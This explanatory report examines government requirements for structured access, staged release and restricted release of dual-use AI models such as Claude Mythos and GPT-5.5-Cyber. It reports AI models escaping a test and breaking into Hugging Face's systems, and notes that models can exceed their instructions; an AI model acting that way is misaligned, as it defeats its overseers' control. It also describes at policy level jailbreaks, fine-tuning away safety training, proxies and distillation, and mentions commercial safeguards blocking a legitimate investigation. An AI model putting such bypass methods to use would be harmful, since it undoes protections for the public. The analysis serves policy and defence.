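# Government requirements for structured access or restricted release of dual-use AI systems

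## What does it mean to restrict access to a dual-use AI system?

A dual-use AI system can be used both for legitimate purposes and to cause serious harm. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help engineers repair them and criminals exploit them. Restricting the release of such a system means withholding it, delaying it, or limiting who may use it and for what tasks. Until recently, the companies that built these systems mostly made those decisions alone. In 2026 the United States government began to intervene, with a voluntary review of the most capable models before release and an export-control directive restricting access to a model already in service. Whether governments should require restrictions, and which ones, depends a good deal on how models are released, because some forms of release cannot be reversed.

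### One ability, two uses

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model for a few weeks and found thousands of flaws that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The maintainers have since patched both, but until then an attacker could have used the same knowledge. The model could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system.

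Biology has a similar problem with protein-design tools, which generate new protein sequences to fit a shape or function that the user specifies. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (Brackmann, Reiners and colleagues, 2026) lists the benefits of computational design: proteins that bind to influenza or the COVID-19 virus, better ways to detect dangerous agents, and a COVID-19 vaccine approved in South Korea and the UK. The tools could also design a protein that works like a known toxin but shares little of its sequence. Companies that make DNA to order might miss such a protein, because they screen orders mainly by comparing sequences with those of known dangerous agents. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* tested this risk. Its paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, reports that open-source software could rewrite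 proteins of concern so that screening tools did not reliably detect them. The researchers then built patches that greatly improved detection. A design does no harm by itself, as Brackmann and colleagues stress, and making the protein still takes a laboratory and skill. But most of the design tools are already openly available, so restrictions on those tools would come late.

Shevlane (2022) pointed out in *Structured Access* that AI is dual-use on two levels. People can use a system directly for harm, and they can also modify a system built only for good purposes to serve bad ones. How easily they can modify a system depends on whether they have the model itself.

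### Weights, services and fine-tuning

A model is a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without permission. Most users never have the weights. They use an app, or connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), while the company runs the model on its computers and sends back only the outputs.

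An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many "open" releases leave out the training data or full code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. The weights matter most for misuse, because they are what a user needs to repurpose the model.

People usually repurpose a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This costs far less than the original training. A developer might fine-tune a model to draft medical notes or to handle a minority language that the original company neglected. The same technique can remove safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some safeguards are filters on the company's servers that check inputs and outputs, and a person who runs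 a downloaded model can leave them off. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and further training can undo them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 in computing costs. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users did so while adapting a model for a harmless purpose.

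A company that hosts a model can respond to problems by watching for suspicious use, capping the number of requests, closing an account, repairing a safeguard for every user at once, or retiring the model. Toh and Jain observe that the developer loses all of these options for any copy of the weights that someone downloads. Websites that distribute models can take a file down, which deters casual users. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a motivated person can still get a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere, and that the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, unlike a hosted release, and a government that objects afterwards can do little about it.

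### The range of release

Public debate tends to treat release as a choice between open and closed. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, set out a finer scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels, from fully closed to fully open, on the basis of systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. In adapted form, with some newer examples, the gradient looks like this:

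| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release, or internal use only | Nothing directly | Everything | Google's Imagen, when first announced |
| Vetted partners | Approved organisations use the model for agreed purposes | Who has access, what they do, when it ends | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Public service through an app | Anyone with an account enters requests and receives outputs | Use, safeguards, withdrawal | Midjourney |
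| Public service through an API | Users build the model into their own products and can sometimes fine-tune it on the company's servers | The same, including limits on the rate of use | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware runs, alters and copies the model | Almost nothing, once copies are out | DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, training code and data | Anyone with the resources also rebuilds the model from the start | Almost nothing | GPT-J |

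The public cannot reach a model in the top row, but the company that made it may still use it internally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers already use AI systems internally to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work. A rule against release would not restrict that use unless it explicitly covered internal use.

Vetting users is also a separate decision from the technical form of access. Solaiman calls it gating and finds it much stronger for a hosted model, where the operator can revoke an account, than for a download, where an approved recipient can share the file. Even hosting restricts access only while the weights stay secure. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, ahead of a planned release of the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

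With tighter restrictions, fewer outside researchers can examine the system, and a few large companies gain more say over who benefits from it and on what terms. Open weights let users keep sensitive data on their own machines and adapt a model in ways no company would bother to do for them. Solaiman presents these as trade-offs and does not name one correct level of access. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of open weights may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

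### Structured access

The term "structured access" comes from Shevlane (2022), who used it for an arrangement in which developers offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with an AI system instead of handing the system over. Users can use the system but do not get the information needed to rebuild or alter it.

Restricting access involves two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what purposes, and which of its capabilities are available. They can be built into the software or into the procedures around it. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet customers and reject those who want it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from altering or copying the system to get around the use controls. Keeping the weights private is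 the most obvious of these.

Shevlane argues for this approach by pointing to the weakness of the alternative, which is to publish some information about a system and withhold the rest. Microsoft researchers tried that with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. This made the model unusable for anyone without the code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose. The researchers could not have permitted good uses and blocked bad ones by publishing a different selection of information, because the same "how to" knowledge enables both.

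Shevlane's main early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which customers had to apply to use and could reach only through the company's interface. The Mythos release follows the same pattern, but for a model with a much more dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported roughly 50 partners in the first group and announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join them. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access, depending on their work.

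### Staged release and the example of GPT-2

The growth of the Mythos programme is also a case of staged release, in which a developer opens a model to larger and larger groups, or publishes stronger and stronger versions, and checks for problems between stages. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, which was new at the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was withholding the full model for fear that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

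OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the research and monitoring between releases. Four research institutions studied the unreleased versions under legal agreements or through a secure interface. One of them, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI's staff monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but hardly anyone attempting it. When the full model came out, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

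It is hard to know what the delay achieved. It gave researchers time to study the model and work on detecting machine-written text. But the lack of visible misuse may only mean that GPT-2 was not very useful to criminals, or that the capable ones stayed off public forums, a possibility that Solaiman and colleagues raised themselves. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and one group later published a similar one. A developer that holds a model back gains only as much time as its competitors need to match it, unless they hold theirs back too.

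No law required any of this. OpenAI chose the stages, picked the partners and decided when to stop. In 2019 it asked governments only to consider monitoring the technology's spread and effects more systematically. Staged release, structured access and Solaiman's gradient all began as descriptions of choices developers make about their own products.

### What a government can demand

A government can turn those choices into duties. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, listed possible forms of these duties in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They include bans on publishing weights, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, limits on access through an API, compulsory staged release, and official approval before a release. Through these measures, a government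 can ask four different things of a developer.

**A test or notice before release.** The developer must tell the government about a coming model, or let officials or an outside laboratory examine it. This alone gives the government information but no power to stop the release. The US currently has a voluntary version. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers can give the government access to certain frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day) for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

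A **delay** requires the developer to hold the model back for a fixed period or until some condition is met, such as the repair of flaws the model has exposed. It can apply to open-weight models as well as hosted ones, because it takes effect before anyone can download the weights. Its value depends on how defenders use the time and how soon someone else releases a comparable model.

The government can set conditions on who gets access by requiring identity checks, limiting use to approved organisations or purposes, or excluding certain countries. These conditions amount to compulsory structured access, and they work properly only if the developer keeps the weights. Requiring them therefore rules out open-weight release, even if the rule doesn't mention it.

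The government can **ban a model's release or order its withdrawal** when people already use it. The US directive of June 2026 ordered a withdrawal. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), legal commentators saw it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model, since earlier controls had covered shipments of chips or transfers of weights. Customers of a hosted model can lose access without notice, and their contracts usually give them no remedy. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would bind the developer and perhaps the websites that distribute it, but copies people had already downloaded would still work.

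In practice these demands overlap. A compulsory test with no deadline delays release, and a rule that nobody may release a model without official approval is a ban that the government lifts case by case. A measure's name is therefore a poor guide to how much power it gives officials. It is more useful to ask whether the developer may release the model if officials do nothing.

A government can also withhold models that it built or commissioned. In these cases it acts as an owner or customer, so it doesn't need regulatory power over the developer. For a commissioned model, however, it needs a contract that gives it control over the weights.

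## How does structured access work, and how does it fail?

A government that sets conditions on who may use a hosted model relies on the operator to enforce them. A security engineer might ask the model to write a program that exploits a known software flaw, to check that the company's repair works, and a criminal could type the same words. The operator can't tell the two apart from the text alone, a difficulty that OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes. The operator therefore also checks who is asking and what the account does over time.

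### One request, from sign-up to suspension

The engineer first has to prove who they are. Under the rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual presents a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also asks for a photo of an ID, which a company called Persona processes, according to Willison (2026). These checks keep out anonymous users and make it harder for banned users to return under a new name, but they don't reveal what a correctly identified person intends. Anthropic therefore asks applicants to describe their work, and for riskier access it wants evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Staff have to read all this, and Anthropic aims to decide the simplest applications in two days and those from professional attack-testers in two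 weeks, though high demand has made the two-week reviews run late.

Approval puts the account in an access tier, which determines the safeguards that apply to it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much these safeguards can differ. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working attack on a published flaw. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the attack but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive, would also run it. Anyone who steals an approved login gets its tier too, so OpenAI and Anthropic both require phishing-resistant logins for their more permissive access. Anthropic also makes customers replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to connect, at least every seven days.

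The request then goes through an input filter, usually a separate AI model (a "classifier") trained to recognise dangerous requests. Fable 5, the version of Anthropic's Mythos-class model for the general public, has filters that sort cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. According to IT Brief New Zealand, they block ransomware and sabotage, but also "high-risk dual use" work such as exploit development and authorised attack tests. Our engineer would get no further without approval. The operator has to decide where to draw each line and move it when it proves wrong. Anthropic later allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. Strict filters hinder honest users, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

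If the request passes the filter, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. OpenAI's figures suggest that this training can stop most advanced cyber requests on its own. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often OpenAI's models would carry out such requests, which included bypassing a login and chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% in a tier that removes the outside filters, so the model itself was refusing nearly everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The test measured willingness to answer and did not measure how well the models resist someone who disguises a request.

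An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. It can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent, but the operator has to run it on every answer without slowing the service too much. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for some of the company's products. Customers of its Claude Security tool choose code for Mythos 5 to scan and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot give the model other instructions.

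A patient attacker can split a job into pieces that each look harmless, and the operator may need a record of earlier requests to see the pattern. But some customers want the operator to store nothing. Anthropic requires nearly everyone in its cyber programme to accept data retention, but exempts some organisations. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also warns that when people use its models through another company's cloud platform, OpenAI may know less about the user, their environment and the purpose of a request.

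Automated systems flag suspicious accounts, and staff decide what to do about them. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion". Suspending an account blocks further requests, but the user keeps any exploit they have already saved.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used the most restrictive version of this system for Claude Mythos Preview, choosing the users itself. In April 2026 it named launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and it admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay.

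By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. The best check on the model's accuracy comes from open-source software, where Mythos Preview reported 6,202 high or critical flaws. Human reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical.

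Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The gap was partly because many reports were still recent and some patches are released without an announcement. But a restricted release protects people only once someone fixes the flaws and users install the fixes. These results also don't show whether the access controls worked, because they measure what defenders found, not whether anyone misused the model.

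Access widened in steps, with roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries joining in June. Each had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. They reportedly included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

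In the June announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic said this was possible because it blocked dual-use cyber work altogether, so the filters did not have to distinguish engineers from criminals. The US government's directive interrupted that release within days. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the top tier of its verification programme.

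### Trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI began with a broader view of who should have access. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, and in April it announced plans to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that access should instead depend on objective checks of identity and trustworthiness. But it offered its more permissive models to a smaller group, releasing GPT-5.5-Cyber first to defenders of critical infrastructure in May.

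That month OpenAI also launched Daybreak, which combines its security tools with the access programme. In August it split access into two tiers, Blue and Red. Organisations that join accept OpenAI's special terms, which make their application answers part of the contract. Since September, individuals have had to log in with a hardware security key.

OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system. A separate project with the security firm Trail of Bits helps volunteers who maintain open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page listed 858 issues found across 41 projects, 263 patches produced and 143 accepted. As with Glasswing, far fewer issues have been fixed than found.

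On the help pages of Anthropic and OpenAI, the tiers stood like this around the beginning of December 2026:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Identity or business check, short-lived API keys |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attack tests, exploit development | Up to 75 users, background checks, company-controlled devices |
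| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 users, the same checks and more |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on the newest, GPT-6.2 | Internal use only, no resale |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber | The same, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

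The two schemes have grown more alike. OpenAI now keeps its most permissive access for organisations, and Anthropic lets individuals apply for its lowest tier. The companies also have less freedom to choose their partners. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) relayed a CNBC report in July that the government had to approve both partner lists, although the White House called participation voluntary.

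### How well safeguards hold

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for them by having its experts pose as attackers. By December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the forbidden answers they produced were about as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

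The effort required to break safeguards had risen a great deal, though. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The later one took more than seven hours and a new technique, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The test measured whether the model complied, not whether a beginner could use its answers, so neither figure shows how much harm those answers could do.

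Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI got most other kinds of harmful request past the safeguards much more easily. AISI suggests that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because a company can block them without turning away many honest users. Cybersecurity, by contrast, has many harmless uses. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI, testing GPT-5.5 in 2026, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks.

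More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public contest in which people attacked AI systems, AISI found almost no relation between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack. The strength of safeguards seems to depend mostly on how much a company spends on building and testing them, and a government could require that spending.

Fable 5 had broader filters and did better in some tests. Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, which Anthropic disputed, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence then ran automated attacks on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model,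 Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that most attacks failed and that the successful ones came mainly from methods that adapted as they went. The dispute is partly over what counts as a jailbreak, and Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating how serious one is.

A safeguard that an expert can break in a day may still be worth having, partly because hours of attempts from one account give the operator time to notice and close the account. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and criminals being able to use it cheaply. On the evidence so far, a rule requiring unbreakable safeguards would amount to a ban.

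### False accounts, copied models and stolen weights

An attacker may find it easier to get an account than to break a filter. A person can apply with someone else's documents, or a genuine customer can sell their login. A reseller can set up a proxy, a server that forwards requests from many strangers through one approved account, so the operator sees a single customer. OpenAI's terms forbid resale and proxying, but detecting them means looking for signs such as unusual volume, scattered locations or requests that don't fit the customer's stated work. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. This makes a stolen key less useful, but it won't stop an approved customer who runs the proxy from its own network.

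Ordinary commercial access has already failed to keep out a determined state. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group against about thirty targets in late 2025. The group automated most of the operation by building its own software around a commercially available model.

Copying a model through its answers, known as distillation, takes many more requests. The copier asks the model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the replies. The copy is usually imperfect, but the copier holds its weights and can run it without the original operator's filters. Most of the questions may be harmless in themselves, such as ordinary programming tasks, so the operator has to look for volume and repetition, and a copier can spread the questions over many false accounts. Fable 5's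 filters also look for distillation requests, according to Bansal. Filters that block only dangerous answers would not solve the problem. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so a copy that learned enough of that skill could also gain some of the hacking ability.

Fine-tuning services are another weakness of structured access. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used one to remove a closed model's protections, though the operator can at least detect such training and cancel the result.

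Anyone who steals a model's weights bypasses every step described so far. Outsiders can break in, and staff can copy the weights or help someone else get them. A company can reduce the risk by letting only a few people access the weights, requiring two of them to approve any transfer, and limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them. An employee who approves applications could also admit a fake customer, and a member of an approved security team could use the access for personal purposes. Anthropic requires background checks in its upper tiers to address this last risk. Models can also go beyond their instructions, which vetting people does not prevent. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry this risk and advises customers to run them in isolated environments.

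### Why nationality is hard to check

The June 2026 directive required Anthropic to block every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. According to RUSI, the company suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying.

An online service normally knows a user's account, payment method and network address. The address gives a rough location, which the user can disguise with a virtual private network, and a payment card shows which bank issued it. Neither shows citizenship, so these records would look much the same for a Canadian living in Texas as for a US citizen living there. Even the identity checks for vetted users may not establish citizenship, because Anthropic accepts driving licences, which many foreign residents hold.

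Users' identities are harder to check when the customer is a business. The operator verifies the company, whose administrator then adds employees without a new application. When a hospital builds a model into its software, every request arrives with the hospital's key, regardless of who typed it. To apply a nationality rule fully, an operator would need proof of citizenship from every end user, including its customers' customers, and a rule for people with two passports. That may be feasible for a team of 25 named testers, but a public service couldn't do it overnight. Governments can more easily enforce rules about which organisations have access, or which countries a service may operate in, though users can get around those too.

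### What a regulator would need to inspect

After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI could not verify the final version. A regulator therefore needs to test the version that customers use and to be told about changes that could weaken its safeguards. It also needs a version without safeguards, to judge how much the safeguards hold back. Companies have voluntarily given testers some of this access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave several versions of its filters to AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before and after release. The company used the weaknesses that testers found to improve the filters.

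To check whether the right people have accounts, which filter tests don't show, an inspector would have to read a sample of approved and rejected applications, see which customers are exempt from data retention, and find out how quickly staff deal with flagged accounts. Customers vouch for much of their own security. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have controls such as background checks, so an inspector would need to visit a few to confirm this. With legal permission, inspectors could also try to buy access from a reseller or apply under a false identity. To check the security of the model weights, they would need the records of who has opened or moved the files.

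Toh and Jain note that developers who assign their own access tiers can act quickly but lack independent verification, and they recommend an outside evaluation body. How much such a body may see is unsettled. RUSI points out that under the EU's code of practice, outside evaluators should get "appropriate access", a term the code does not define, and that companies are reluctant to open their systems to the EU's AI Office because it is also their regulator.

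## Why would a government mandate restrictions instead of leaving them to developers?

Anthropic and OpenAI held back their strongest hacking models before any law required it, so a model's danger alone doesn't justify a mandate. Supporters also have to show that without one, developers would release some models too early or too widely, and that officials would do better.

### Who pays for misuse

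A company that releases a model collects the revenue, but if a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model three months early would earn a company $50 million and cause $200 million in expected damage to other people, while lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company $20 million. The company would gain $30 million, so it has a financial reason to release the model early even though the damage is four times the revenue.

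Liability law could in principle correct this without giving officials any say over releases. If victims could recover the full $200 million, the company would wait. In practice, a victim has to learn which model the attacker used, prove that it made a difference, and find a defendant who can pay. A large enough disaster would bankrupt most developers before they had compensated everyone. Gomes (2026) adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that liability gives commercial firms an incentive to be careful but does little about non-commercial misuse.

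The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raise a different objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A limit on releases puts the burden on a company that built a tool, and on the public that could have used it, when someone else commits the crime. The objection is fair, but police often can't reach a criminal group abroad, while a developer can refuse to serve it. That is a reason to place some duty on developers, though the duty could be to maintain good safeguards or carry insurance rather than to withhold the model.

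### The price of waiting

A company that wants to delay releasing a model may be unable to, because its competitors would win the customers in the meantime. In May 2026 Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly reached similar cyber ability already. Companies also have no shared standard for release. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish the weights of a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish.

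If a rule binds every company, none falls behind its competitors by delaying a release. Such a rule also deals with a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should ignore that possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A government can make that decision for the whole field, at least within its own country.

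The case for a mandate depends on how the least cautious capable company behaves. In 2026 the two leading companies restricted their models despite fierce competition, which seems to weaken that case. Restriction can even be good for business. RUSI notes that some people saw the Mythos release as a publicity stunt, and that being one of the government's trusted partners may be worth money. But a company in the lead can be cautious more easily than one trying to catch up, so the leaders' restraint is little evidence of how other companies will behave.

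The limited reach of national law is a bigger problem. If foreign companies keep releasing comparable models, a national rule puts the country's whole industry at a competitive disadvantage, rather than just the company that chooses to wait. A rule can also weaken competition at home, since large companies can more easily pay for tests and lawyers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and gated releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies.

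### One willing releaser

Developers might release too much even if none of them cared about money, because when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think that publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

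Their model makes this precise. Suppose that N developers could each release a certain kind of model, and that the release has a true value V to society, which is negative. No developer knows V. Each makes an estimate, which equals V plus a random error, and releases the model if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the error, the chance that a given developer wrongly releases is

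p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Let V be −1 and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes it is about 50% with four developers, 58% with five and 82% with ten, even though nobody in this model is greedy or biased towards release. These figures assume that the errors are independent. Developers who rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them raises the risk by less.

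Bostrom and colleagues describe several remedies. The developers could share their evidence before anyone acts, or each could require a larger expected benefit before acting because it may be the most optimistic. They could also defer to a common procedure, such as a majority vote or a law, even when they disagree with the result. Such cooperation can work without a government. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different sources until they had discussed its safety, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference the following February. A law becomes more useful when the group is large, its members are rivals, or one of them refuses to join.

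But national law can recreate the problem between countries, because the country that views a release most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Vetoes cause the reverse problem. If five agencies must each approve a model, the most pessimistic one decides. Under the same assumptions about errors, a beneficial model with a true value of +1 would have a 58% chance of being blocked. The curse therefore supports making a single joint decision rather than requiring a long chain of approvals or letting each party decide alone.

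Another objection is that many people who acted against the wishes of their peers did a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have led to better outcomes in the past. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an online forum, argues that people already face strong pressure to conform and that a general rule of deference would slow progress. It accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but argues that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor in its spread.

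That may be true of nuclear weapons, but it is less convincing for AI, where some companies publish capable models because they believe in openness. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. Still, the historical objection is a good reason to keep a mandate narrow. The case for a joint decision is much stronger for a model that can break into power grids than for AI research in general.

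### Secret information and permanent mistakes

Governments sometimes know about dangers that developers don't. An intelligence agency might have learned that a hostile group is looking for help with a particular weapon, or that many water treatment plants share an unrepaired flaw. A developer without this information could assess its model honestly and still underestimate the danger.

Outsiders can't check a decision based on secret information. RUSI makes this criticism of Executive Order 14409, under which a classified threshold determines which models the government wants to see early. Officials could be mistaken, or could use security as cover for a dispute with a company. A government could reduce the problem by briefing company staff who have security clearance and letting an independent judge or inspector see the evidence. But once the company knows about the threat, it may hold the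 model back voluntarily. Secret information is therefore primarily a reason to brief the company, and it supports an order mainly when the company still refuses or the source is too sensitive to reveal.

Officials also need the skill to interpret what they know. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes how the US government chose a voluntary process in early June 2026, restricted two companies' models less than two weeks later, and lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Lawfare recommends hiring more technical staff. Without them, a government may understand a model less well than its developer does, even if it knows more about the attackers.

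If a delay turns out to be unnecessary, the developer can still publish the weights a month later, but if publication turns out to be a mistake, nobody can recall the copies. This irreversibility is a reason to delay when people are unsure, even if officials know no more than developers.

Delaying a release can also do permanent damage, because an organisation that suffers a break-in for lack of the best defensive tools doesn't get its data back. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with the investigation, so its staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Publishing the weights will also be just as irreversible next year, so irreversibility justifies a delay only if someone will use the time to learn more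 about the model or prepare for it.

### What defenders can do with the time

The most practical argument for a mandate is that it gives defenders time to prepare before a capability spreads. How much they can prepare depends on the type of harm. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how to judge whether publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers or defenders more, and most of their approach also applies to releasing a model.

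How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. It most helps those who can apply a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. Publication helps defenders more when a remedy exists, many people will work on it, and it can easily reach everyone who needs it.

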